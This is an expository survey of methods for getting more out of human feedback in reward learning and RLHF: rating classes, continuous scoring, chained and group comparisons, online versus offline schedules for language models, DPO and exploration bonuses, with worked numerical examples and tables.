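Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let eight people choose how many classes to use. They used between four and 12, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The raters may have been inconsistent, or they may have cared about something the true reward leaves out.

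Their method, R4, does not need boundaries between classes. The program picks one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted reward. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The program uses a smooth approximation to the ranks so that it can compute which small changes in the predictions would reduce the loss. Two clips from the same class never appear in the same ranking, so the reward model can give them different scores.

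Each participant rated 100 clips per task. Seven rated a robot arm that reaches for a target, and six rated a hopping robot. Kharyal and colleagues then trained agents on the same ratings with R4 and with White's loss. R4's agents learned faster and scored higher on both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody compared clips, so the study doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons are easier to give.

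Kharyal and colleagues also compared R4 with White's loss and with PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from comparisons between pairs of clips. R4 ended with the highest scores on four of the six simulated robot tasks. Each method had the same number of answers, so the comparison methods would need a person to watch twice as many clips. However, a program based the ratings on the true reward, so the scale was consistent except for deliberate changes. Early in training, the program divided poor behaviour into several classes, then merged them once the agent improved, to imitate a person whose standards rise.

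In the human study, each participant's ratings trained separate reward models, so different scales never mixed. Mixing is harder to avoid when a designer divides a large batch among many raters, because one person's 3 out of 4 may be another's 8 out of 12. One remedy would be to calculate R4's loss separately for each rater and add the results. But each rater would then have to judge enough clips to fill several classes, whereas even a single comparison from a rater is useful.

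### Scoring the agent as it learns

Scores can also come from a person who watches the agent continuously. *Pref-GUIDE* reuses data from an earlier study, GUIDE, in which 50 people scored learning agents on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. They scored agents playing a bowling game for five minutes, and a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek for ten minutes each. The agents learned from these scores immediately, along with occasional rewards from the game. After the person left, a reward model fitted to the scores supplied new ones.

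This produces about two scores a second, far more than people can give by comparing pairs. But people scored similar moments inconsistently, which the researchers attribute largely to changing expectations. Some of this apparent inconsistency may instead be good judgement, because each recorded moment contains only three images and the agent's actions, and does not show where the agent has already searched. Entering an empty corner for the second time deserves a lower score than entering it for the first.

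*Pref-GUIDE* assumes that a person's standard stays about the same for five seconds. It turns each run of ten consecutive scores into 45 comparisons, in which the moment with the higher score wins. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale's range, or 0.1, they tie. Scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15 would give two wins for the first moment and a tie between the others. Each run starts one score after the previous one, so a ten-minute session with about 1,200 scores provides nearly 10,800 different pairs.

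None of these pairs directly compares behaviour from the second minute with behaviour from the ninth, so the reward model has to infer that comparison from moments that resemble each other. Even so, the agents performed worse when the researchers removed either the short window or the allowance for ties.

### Fifty people with separate reward models

The researchers first trained one reward model per person and used it to guide that person's agent for another 15 minutes of bowling or 50 minutes of the other games. They reported results separately for the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, because the GUIDE study had found that these people trained better agents. In this group, *Pref-GUIDE* beat GUIDE's original reward model on all three games. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure hunt.

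In the next version, all 50 reward models vote on every pair of moments. Suppose 30 models predict a higher reward for the first moment, ten predict a higher reward for the second and ten predict nearly equal rewards. Counting each tie as half a vote gives the first moment a share of (30 + 5) / 50, or 0.7. A final reward model learns to predict this share instead of a win or loss.

Voting produced the best agents in both groups. On the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, they beat agents trained on a detailed, expert-written reward function. But voting used feedback from 50 people, about 500 minutes for each of the longer games, while each of the other agents used ten minutes from one person. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons together, which did better than voting at bowling but worse on the other two games. The researchers think conflicting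 answers about similar moments interfered with its training. A simple majority vote, which treats 26 votes out of 50 the same as 50 out of 50, also did worse than using the vote share.

They suggest that voting dilutes the noise from less reliable people. However, models from the 15 people with the lowest test scores voted with the majority about as often as models from the 15 with the highest. Agreement with the majority isn't the same as accuracy, but this result provides little evidence that the lower group's models were much noisier.

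All 50 people could watch different agents at the same time, so adding raters would not lengthen the human part of the process. Each session is still highly sequential because the agent changes as the person scores it. The voting step comes afterwards and needs no further answers from the raters.

### Linking comparisons in a chain

Reusing a trajectory the rater has already seen also gets more from each answer. In SeqRank, a method from Hwang, Lee and colleagues' *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the rater compares each new trajectory with the previous one, as the exoskeleton wearers did with gaits. The method then infers further pairs by transitivity, so if the rater prefers A to B and B to C, it adds a comparison in which A beats C.

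Suppose trajectories A, B, C and D have true qualities of 2, 1, 4 and 3. The rater compares A with B, B with C, and C with D. The table shows what the program records if all three answers are right, and if only the middle one is wrong.

| Pair | Better trajectory | Recorded winner, all answers right | Recorded winner, middle answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A |
| B and C | C | C | B (wrong) |
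| C and D | C | C | C |
| A and C | C | None | A (wrong) |
| A and D | D | None | A (wrong) |
| B and D | D | None | B (wrong) |

With correct answers, the program can't infer any more pairs, because quality falls from A to B, rises to C and falls again to D. The wrong answer, that B beats C, makes quality appear to fall all the way from A to D. The program then infers the other three pairs incorrectly, so four of the six are wrong.

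A mistake can also do less damage. If the true order were A, B, C, D from best to worst, correct answers would give all six pairs. A wrong middle answer would break the chain and leave three pairs, one of them wrong. Hwang and colleagues' theory assumes that raters never make mistakes, so it covers neither case.

SeqRank's second version, root pairwise comparison, compares each new trajectory with the best so far, as in the running champion method. With the same four trajectories, the rater prefers A to B, C to A and C to D, and the program infers that C beats B. If the rater wrongly prefers A to C, the rater next compares D with A and prefers D. The program then correctly infers that D beats B but wrongly infers that D beats C, so two of the five recorded pairs are wrong.

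### Which chains have to wait

Unlike the champion version, which has to wait for each answer, the plain chain can run in parallel because the program can choose the order of the trajectories before anyone answers. One person can compare A with B while others compare B with C and C with D. But every rater then has to watch two new clips, whereas one person working along the chain has already seen one of them.

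For a long chain, Hwang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.39 pairs per answer, including the answer itself. A direct count gives about 1.44 if the trajectories are in random order. Two trajectories d places apart then form a pair with probability 2 / (d + 1)!, because the answers between them must all favor the earlier trajectory in each comparison or all favor the later one. The average is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/60 and so on. The champion version approaches two pairs per answer.

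A knockout tournament allows the same kind of inference. The table compares four schedules of seven answers each, assuming that the trajectories are in random order and the rater makes no mistakes.

| Schedule | Trajectories | Rounds | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| Chain | 8 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Running champion | 8 | 7 | 10.6 |
| Knockout | 8 | 3 | 12 |

The knockout gives more pairs than the running champion and takes fewer than half as many rounds. Hwang and colleagues did not test it. One disadvantage with a single rater is that each of the first four matches involves two new clips.

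Inferred pairs also add less information than the same number of pairs that raters compared directly. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C, so the inferred pair mainly gives the original answers more weight in training.

In the experiments, the champion version still beat separate pairs, with an average reward 29% higher on five simulated movement tasks and a success rate 25% higher on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The plain chain gained only 10% and 1%. Since both versions add inferred pairs, much of the champion's advantage may come from repeatedly testing new behaviour against the best so far. The results varied a lot between tasks. With 1,000 simulated answers on a walking quadruped, separate pairs reached a reward of 354, the chain 480 and the champion version 729, averaged over ten runs. On a two-legged walker, the difference between 863 and 908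 was small enough to be chance.

Hwang and colleagues also tested SeqRank with 35 people. Five trained a running cheetah from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 adjusted an already trained one with 20 answers. In the first group, reward was 48% higher with the champion version than with separate pairs, and 39% higher with the chain, though five people are too few for a precise estimate. Average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5 for the champion version, 3.0 for the chain and 2.2 for separate pairs. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite. In a further test, a real robot arm had to place a block on a target. After 800 answers, it succeeded 50.5% of the time with the champion version, 41.0% with the chain and 34.4% with separate pairs.

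### Comparing groups on one screen

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the rater see a whole batch of behaviour and decide what to compare. The program groups clips with similar movements, divides each group into smaller ones, and displays them as rings in a circular chart. Clicking a segment opens its videos. The rater selects two groups, removes or moves any clips that don't fit, and says which group is better. Coloured lines show earlier comparisons, and grey lines mark pairs on which three reward models disagree.

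If one group has five clips and the other has three, the program draws five pairs that together include every clip at least once. The researchers found that using all 15 possible pairs often led to policies that stopped improving too early.

The program can suggest groups so that the rater doesn't have to make every choice. It looks for two groups of similar size whose predicted rewards are consistent within each group but uncertain between them. In simulations on six tasks, a rater that accepted only these suggestions supplied about 1,210 pairs from 400 group comparisons. When limited to the same number of pairs, it did worse than ordinary comparisons. A simulated rater that chose its own groups did better than ordinary comparisons on all six tasks, but it chose them using the true rewards, which a person would have to judge by watching the videos.

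The human study involved ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. They taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. After half an hour of training, they gave feedback with each tool in seven three-minute rounds, and the program retrained the models for about two minutes between rounds. The researchers varied which tool came first and asked people to follow the group tool's suggestions about two thirds of the time.

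| | Ordinary comparisons | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose recorded winner was wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |
| People whose better policy came from this tool | 3 | 7 |

The group tool also produced 87% more pairs in the same time, but pairs from the same group comparison are not independent. If someone prefers the wrong group of eight, that one mistake can produce eight wrong pairs, so the gain in information is probably much smaller than 87%.

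The evidence that the group tool produces better policies is weak. If the two tools were equally good, the group tool would still have about a 17% chance of winning at least seven times out of ten. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The average reward favours the group tool more strongly, but it depends partly on a few very good runs, the best of which scored over 2,500.

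Most participants liked having an overview and more control but found the tool harder to use. One said it allowed more comparisons but took more mental effort. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and focused, well-trained users, so the method suits a few experts better than a large crowd.

Both tools used the same number of rounds, but the group tool let raters choose clips themselves within a round. A rater who notices that all the suggested clips show the robot falling can look for one in which it almost hops, without waiting for the reward model to learn the difference.

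### Telling whether an update helped

People may also have to decide whether a new policy is better than the old one, as in the direct methods that compare a policy with an altered copy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people can do this. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The program then searched six pretrained policies for the one that best matched the corrections. Participants decided whether to accept this update, and repeated the process five times.

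Before deciding whether to accept an update, one group of participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. A second group saw them on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and had to accept every update. In that group, 65% of the updates improved the average score over 18 boards, so accepting them all was often a mistake.

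When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the board with the largest difference recognised this 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board, the one they had corrected, recognised it only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm, but many people still seem to have assumed that their corrections had helped. People who saw the familiar board were better at judging improvements on that board, recognising 89.8% of them, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the largest difference. The familiar-board group also felt more strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

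Majority voting would widen this difference. If five independent raters each recognised a harmful update 72.7% of the time, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. At 42.0%, the majority would be right only 35% of the time, and adding more raters would lower this further.

Solomon and colleagues used the game's true scores to find the most revealing board. A designer who has only human feedback would need another way to choose, such as picking the board on which the two policies act most differently. Wilson's query by disagreement used a similar rule to choose starting situations. Boards chosen this way can help a rater notice a harmful change, but they are unusual and don't represent everyday performance well. ZPG estimates the average difference between two policies, so it would still need comparisons from ordinary starting situations.

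## Training language models on one large batch or many small ones

Language model developers may collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far more than any of the robot experiments used. The schedule determines which version of the model wrote the responses that raters compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested four schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The best one updated the model after every 64 comparisons, chose its own questions, and needed about a tenth as many comparisons as one large batch.

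### Four schedules for one model

All four schedules started from the same policy, a nine-billion-parameter version of the Gemma language model that had been trained on example responses but not on comparisons. Each training prompt produced one comparison between two responses, and the program grouped the prompts into batches of 64.

| Schedule | Source of the responses that raters compare | Rounds for 200,000 comparisons |
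|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | 1 |
| Periodic | A policy replaced every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons | 8 |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every batch | 3,125 |
| Online with chosen queries | The same, but the program picks the pair it is most uncertain about | 3,125 |

Every schedule uses a reward model. The offline schedule collects all the comparisons, fits the reward model to them, and then trains the policy to score higher. The periodic schedule repeats this process every 400 batches, each time returning to the original policy and fitting a new reward model to all the comparisons so far. Over eight periods, it trains on 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 periods' worth of comparisons, while the offline schedule trains on eight. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining. The online schedules avoid this retraining by making small changes to the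 existing reward model and policy after each batch.

The rater was simulated by another reward model, which Google had built from its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. It also judged the results. A policy's win rate is the average probability that this rater prefers the policy's response to the starting policy's, over 1,000 prompts not used in training. Asghari and colleagues chose a large model so that its preferences would be too complex for the smaller reward models to copy easily. But it applies a single, fixed set of preferences, fatigue doesn't affect its answers, and those answers follow the link function that the learner assumes.

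### One update from 64 comparisons

In the online schedule, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random. After each batch, the program adjusts the reward model to fit the new answers and then adjusts the policy. For a response A paired with a response B, the rule is

change in θ = (p − ½ + ε) × (direction that makes A more likely) − β × (direction that takes the policy away from its anchor)

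Here p is the reward model's estimated probability that the rater prefers A. The anchor is a running average of the policy's recent parameters. It prevents sudden changes but gradually moves with the policy.

If p is 0.7 and we ignore ε for now, the program makes A more likely with a strength of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It also applies the rule to the same pair in reverse order, which makes B less likely with the same strength. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods of this kind improve for a while and then collapse. A developer can go back to a policy from before the collapse or slow down the learning, but both gave worse results than their method.

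To fix this, they add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each strength. If ε is 0.05, the strengths in the example become 0.25 for A and −0.15 for B, so the program raises the probability of good responses more than it lowers that of bad ones. This may work because raising a good response's probability moves probability to a response already judged good, while lowering a bad one's spreads it over all the others, including bad ones that nobody has compared.

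The reward model also lets the policy learn from pairs that the rater never sees. For each prompt in the batch, the program trains the policy on the pair the rater compared and on the two of its 16 responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then takes 64 more prompts, has the policy write 16 responses to each, and trains on two pairs per prompt without asking the rater. For every 64 pairs the rater compares, the policy trains on up to 256.

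### Choosing which two responses to compare

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. The fourth schedule picks the pair for which the reward model's prediction is most uncertain, using an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the shared language model. Each member combines a fixed network of random weights with a network trained on the answers. The fixed networks differ, so the members' predictions continue to differ where there are few answers. This addresses Driss and colleagues' concern that the models in an ensemble can become too similar. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's size.

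The program selects the pair on which the members' predictions vary most for human comparison. This is the disagreement rule from the 2017 experiments, with 100 members instead of three. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The variance was smallest for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and largest for "positive" and "Neutral.", and the reward model would learn much only from the second comparison.

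### Twenty thousand comparisons or 200,000

The schedule with chosen queries needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that the offline schedule reached with 200,000. After that few comparisons, the periodic schedule would still be using its initial policy.

The tenfold saving comes from more than timing. The offline schedule used the update rule without the nudge and trained the policy on random pairs of its responses, while the online schedules trained on the best and worst of 16. Asghari and colleagues refined all four schedules by trial and error, so they could have given the offline schedule the same features if these had helped. Even so, they compared four complete systems. The two online schedules are the most alike, and the one with chosen queries performed better, which is good evidence that the choice of pair matters.

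The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each schedule's win rates:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted numbers. There were only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. The projection is also sensitive to b. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the better schedule as for the offline one. If b were 1.9 times as large, the saving at a million would be about 340-fold. The formula also assumes that both schedules would eventually win every comparison, and 200,000 comparisons are too few to test this.

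### How a delay changes the fastest schedule

The online schedule collects 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64, which takes 313 rounds, while the offline schedule collects 200,000 in one round. Suppose 100 raters work around the clock and each comparison takes a minute. An online round then takes one minute, because each of the 64 comparisons can go to a different rater. The offline round takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. Each round also adds a fixed delay for updating the models, writing new responses and sending them to the raters.

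| Delay per round | Online with chosen queries, 20,000 comparisons | Periodic, 200,000 comparisons | Offline, 200,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 hours | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| 10 minutes | 57 hours | 35 hours | 34 hours |
| 1 hour | 13 days | 41 hours | 34 hours |
| 1 day | 313 days | 9 days | 2.4 days |

The online schedule finishes before the offline one if the delay is shorter than about five and a half minutes. An automated system with raters who are always available might keep the delay that short, but not if people have to check each new model before it goes to raters. The times for the periodic schedule are probably overestimates, since it did better than the offline schedule and should need fewer than 200,000 comparisons to reach the same win rate.

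The slower schedule may still be cheaper, because the online raters work for about 333 hours in total and the offline raters for about 3,333. Larger online batches would be a compromise. With 640 comparisons per batch, 20,000 comparisons would take 32 rounds. With a one-hour delay per round, the online schedule would finish in about 35 hours, almost as soon as the offline schedule and with a tenth of the labour. This works only if the policy still learns as much from each comparison when it waits ten times as long between updates.

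Developers of widely used models have also collected comparisons in repeated rounds. Li, Oh and Li (2025) give Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama as examples in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, but they don't say how long the rounds lasted.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Much of the evidence on how often to refresh the responses comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), the direct method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The derivation starts from the usual goal of training with a reward model, which is to maximise

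average reward − β × (distance from the reference policy)

The reference policy is normally the model before this training. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A small β lets the new policy move further from the reference policy.

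For any reward function r, the best policy has a known formula, which Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, write as

π(A) = π_ref(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy gives response A to a certain prompt, and π_ref(A) is the same for the reference policy. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

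r(A) = β × ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) + β × ln Z

Z is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β × ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β × ln( π(B) / π_ref(B) )

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the raters' answers well, so the policy is in effect its own reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become twice as likely to give A as the reference policy and half as likely to give B. The difference is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, so the policy predicts that 53% of raters prefer A. To predict 73%, it would have to raise the odds of A over B by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A long response consists of many small choices, and spread over 100 words, this is a change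 of about 10% per word.

DPO does not require developers to fit a reward model, run a reinforcement learning algorithm or, in its offline form, generate new responses during training. It does rely on the Bradley-Terry link function and a policy flexible enough to represent the best solution, and it assumes that the agent's choices fully determine the trajectory, as they do in text. The derivation does not require the compared responses to come from the current policy, so developers can use any dataset of comparisons. However, training then provides no direct information about responses unlike those in the dataset.

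### How often to refresh the responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters using DPO. They varied how many training steps passed between updates to the copy of the model that writes the responses. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, an existing reward model ranked several responses to each prompt, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. The last column of the table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where another language model judges the responses.

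| Method | Copy replaced | Mathematics problems solved | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against the average of others to the same prompt.

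Replacing the copy every ten steps worked almost as well as replacing it at every step. On the instructions, 1,500 steps would take 150 rounds instead of 1,500, and the scores differed by 1.5 percentage points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the difference. The version that used 300 rounds scored lower than both, so chance probably explains part of the variation. However, an interval of 100 steps worked well on mathematics but made training too unstable on the instructions, where 32 steps were enough to go through all 1,000 prompts.

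This suggests that Asghari's batches could be larger without losing much, though their method differs from DPO and nobody has tested this. Tang, Guo and colleagues also found that slightly outdated responses did little harm, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They saved all the comparisons from an online run and trained a new policy on them in a partly shuffled order. A little shuffling made no difference, but a lot made the policy much worse.

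Generating new responses during training does not by itself reduce the number of judgements needed. Lanchantin's online runs needed newly ranked responses at every step. With about 31 prompts per step, 1,500 steps would need about 47,000 comparisons for only 1,000 prompts, and more if people had to find the best and worst of several responses. A reward model can rank responses automatically, but human raters would have to be paid for every judgement.

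### New responses and new judgements

Researchers use "offline" in two ways. In Asghari's offline schedule, the raters judge only the starting policy's responses, but the policy still writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. Tang and colleagues would call that training online. For them, an offline method never uses new responses at all. It helps to separate the two questions:

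| | No separate reward model | Reward model scores new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge old responses only | Offline DPO | Asghari's offline schedule |
| Raters also judge new responses | Online DPO with human raters | Asghari's online schedules |

Tang and colleagues compared the two cells in the top row by training two policies with the same loss function, which is related to DPO's. They trained one policy directly on a set of comparisons. They trained the other on its own new responses, as judged by a model trained on the same comparisons. On four datasets (summarising, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat), the policy trained on new responses reached higher peak performance and was generally better at the same distance from the starting policy. This improvement required no comparisons beyond the original set, so a developer can get part of the benefit of online training from a single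 round of questions.

To find the cause, the researchers fully shuffled the saved comparisons from the online run and trained on them offline. The result barely improved on three of the four datasets, even though only the order of the responses had changed. Offline training on responses from the finished online policy improved the starting policy only slightly, although these responses were much better than those in the original dataset. Using responses close to what the starting policy would write worked better, so the match between the responses and the policy seems to matter more than the quality of the responses.

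Offline training directly optimises a policy to identify the preferred response in each pair, and the offline policies did so for 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies were right less than half the time but wrote better responses. Lindner and colleagues similarly found that more accurate reward models did not always lead to better policies. Tang and colleagues also found that the policies became less likely to write even the preferred responses in the dataset, especially with offline training. DPO can lower its loss this way, as long as the probability of the rejected responses falls even further. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests a related cause, that offline methods do not properly restrain the policy when they train only on old responses.

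Asghari and colleagues also tried methods that update the policy from new comparisons without a reward model. The best of these did somewhat better than the offline schedule, which uses a reward model based on old judgements, but clearly worse than the online schedule, which uses both new judgements and a reward model. They had to develop the direct methods themselves, so a better one might narrow the gap.

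Lanchantin's results don't contradict this, even though online DPO did at least as well as GRPO. Both methods got all their judgements on the instructions from the same reward model, so the experiment compares two ways of using a reward model's scores and doesn't test doing without one. Those scores also didn't count towards a budget, whereas each comparison in Asghari's experiment did. There, the reward model made each comparison more useful by scoring pairs that the rater never saw, so a reward model should help most when judgements are scarce.

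The same distinction helps explain why direct methods, which received new votes throughout training, beat a reward model on Zhang and Ying's grid.

### Choosing comparisons for DPO

A direct method can also choose its queries by uncertainty, because a policy trained with DPO contains an implied reward function. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) had the current policy write three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. In each round, the program picked 50 pairs, obtained the answers and trained the policy on them with DPO.

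For each pair, the program calculates how the implied difference in reward would change if each policy parameter changed slightly. It compresses these millions of numbers into a list of 8,192, called x. As in Schlaginhaufen's method, it keeps a running table V of the pairs chosen so far, and it picks the pair with the largest value of

√( xᵀ V⁻¹ x )

Suppose x has only two numbers, and V has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere because most earlier pairs differed in the first number. A pair with x = (1, 0) then scores 0.33 and one with x = (0, 1) scores 1, so the program picks the second. It adds this pair to V immediately, which lowers the score of another pair with x = (0, 1) to 0.71. The program can therefore build a varied batch before it receives any answers.

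Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on three language models and two tasks, summarising posts and answering questions at length. It generally led to responses with higher rewards than random selection or two earlier selection rules did, though with the largest model the methods had similar results on one task. One of the earlier rules chose only from old responses, so the comparison with it partly measures the benefit of using new ones. A reward model supplied all the preference labels and also scored the final responses.

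All the methods used DPO, so these results don't conflict with Asghari's. They show that choosing pairs carefully can improve a direct method, but they don't show whether a direct method can match one that uses a reward model.

Which comparisons work best also depends on the model. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of one model on different example responses, then trained each version on three sets of comparisons. The set that gave the best results for one version gave the worst for the other. Comparisons chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, and counting the judgements used in a single training run does not capture this loss of usefulness.

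### When the best response never appears

Choosing carefully among a policy's responses doesn't help if the policy never writes a good one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail in this way. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Until that response appears in a comparison, the policy has no reason to make it more likely. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays clearly below the best one for at least

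½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds

of one comparison each. Li and Yan report that the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons, were about 0.01 and 0.02. With β at 0.02, the bound is about 260 rounds. At 0.01, it is about 134,000. This is a worst case, but it shows that fresh responses do not guarantee varied ones.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. For each comparison, XPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The bonus makes the current policy less likely to give the reference policy's responses, unless the raters' answers support them. This moves probability towards responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee no longer grows exponentially with 1/β, although it still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

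Li and Yan show that comparing every response with one from the reference policy can also waste questions. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first rare response beats the common one 99.995% of the time and the second beats it 99.97% of the time, so thousands of these comparisons would hardly show which rare response is better. The first would beat the second 88% of the time if they were compared directly. Li and Yan therefore take one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, much as Tucker's exoskeleton wearers compared each gait with the last. The guarantee for this method avoids exponential growth altogether, but it covers only a choice among a fixed list of responses with no prompts.

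Li, Oh and Li found a different problem with these bonuses. In the standard theory, with the KL divergence as the distance, the bonus cancels out and leaves the policy unchanged. Practical versions such as XPO can still work because they use approximations that depart from the theory. Li and colleagues designed bonuses that provably favour rarely written responses, and tested three over three rounds with a reward model as the rater.

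| | Mistral, win rate | Llama, win rate | Difficult mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% | 56.9% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% | – |
| New bonuses | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% | 61.9–62.8% |

The first two columns show how often each trained model beat its own starting version. The improvements are small, and XPO did worse than plain DPO on Llama. The last column comes from a third model, which trained only on problems it had failed to solve in two attempts. It shows the average share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The bonuses helped this model more, as the theory predicts, because it rarely wrote the correct answers.

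Exploration can also start from existing comparisons. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) combines an old dataset with online exploration to reduce the number of new judgements it needs, as PSPL did for simulated control tasks.

### Larger batches of feedback in words

Feedback can also change a language model's instructions instead of its weights. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses long written profiles of users' preferences. Most of a profile is irrelevant to any one task, so one language model condenses it and another does the task using the shorter version. The policy is a set of written instructions for condensing profiles.

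In each round, the program tries the current instructions on a batch of examples and compares the results with stored records of what the user chose or wrote. A language model reads a summary of the successes and failures and revises the instructions. After five revisions, the program keeps the version that scored best on separate examples. The program does all the scoring from these records, without raters.

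Liu and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks, such as writing emails, ranking products and predicting ratings. They varied the number of examples per revision and compared the results with those from using the full profile.

| Examples per revision | Total over five revisions | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 of 13 |
| 10 | 50 | 7 of 13 |
| 20 | 100 | 11 of 13 |

The average change in score rose from −0.33 points with five examples per revision to +2.58 points with 20. Larger batches probably make it easier to distinguish a recurring problem from a single odd case. But the number of revisions stayed at five, so using 20 examples per revision also provided four times as much feedback in total as using five. The experiment shows that more feedback helped within the same number of revisions. To isolate the effect of batch size, the researchers would have to compare five revisions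 based on 20 examples each with 20 revisions based on five each.

In another test, Liu and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions, but 12 of the 13 final sets of instructions had already appeared by the fifth, which suggests that extra revisions may add little. Results on seven tasks were better in the ten-revision runs than in the five-revision runs, but six of those seven used instructions from the first five revisions. The later revisions can't explain those six improvements, so results must vary considerably between runs. Some of the differences between batch sizes may also be due to chance.

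The researchers also compared two ways of choosing the 20 examples. An adaptive selection improved 11 tasks, compared with seven for a fixed selection, and raised the average gain from 1.22 to 2.58 points. It drew equally on examples that the current instructions had fixed, examples they had made worse, and examples that had stayed right or stayed wrong. Both methods used the same number of examples per revision, so this is better evidence for using earlier results to choose the next questions. To sort the examples, however, the program needs results for the pool it chooses from. Those results are easy to get when a program does the scoring, but human raters would have to make more judgements.
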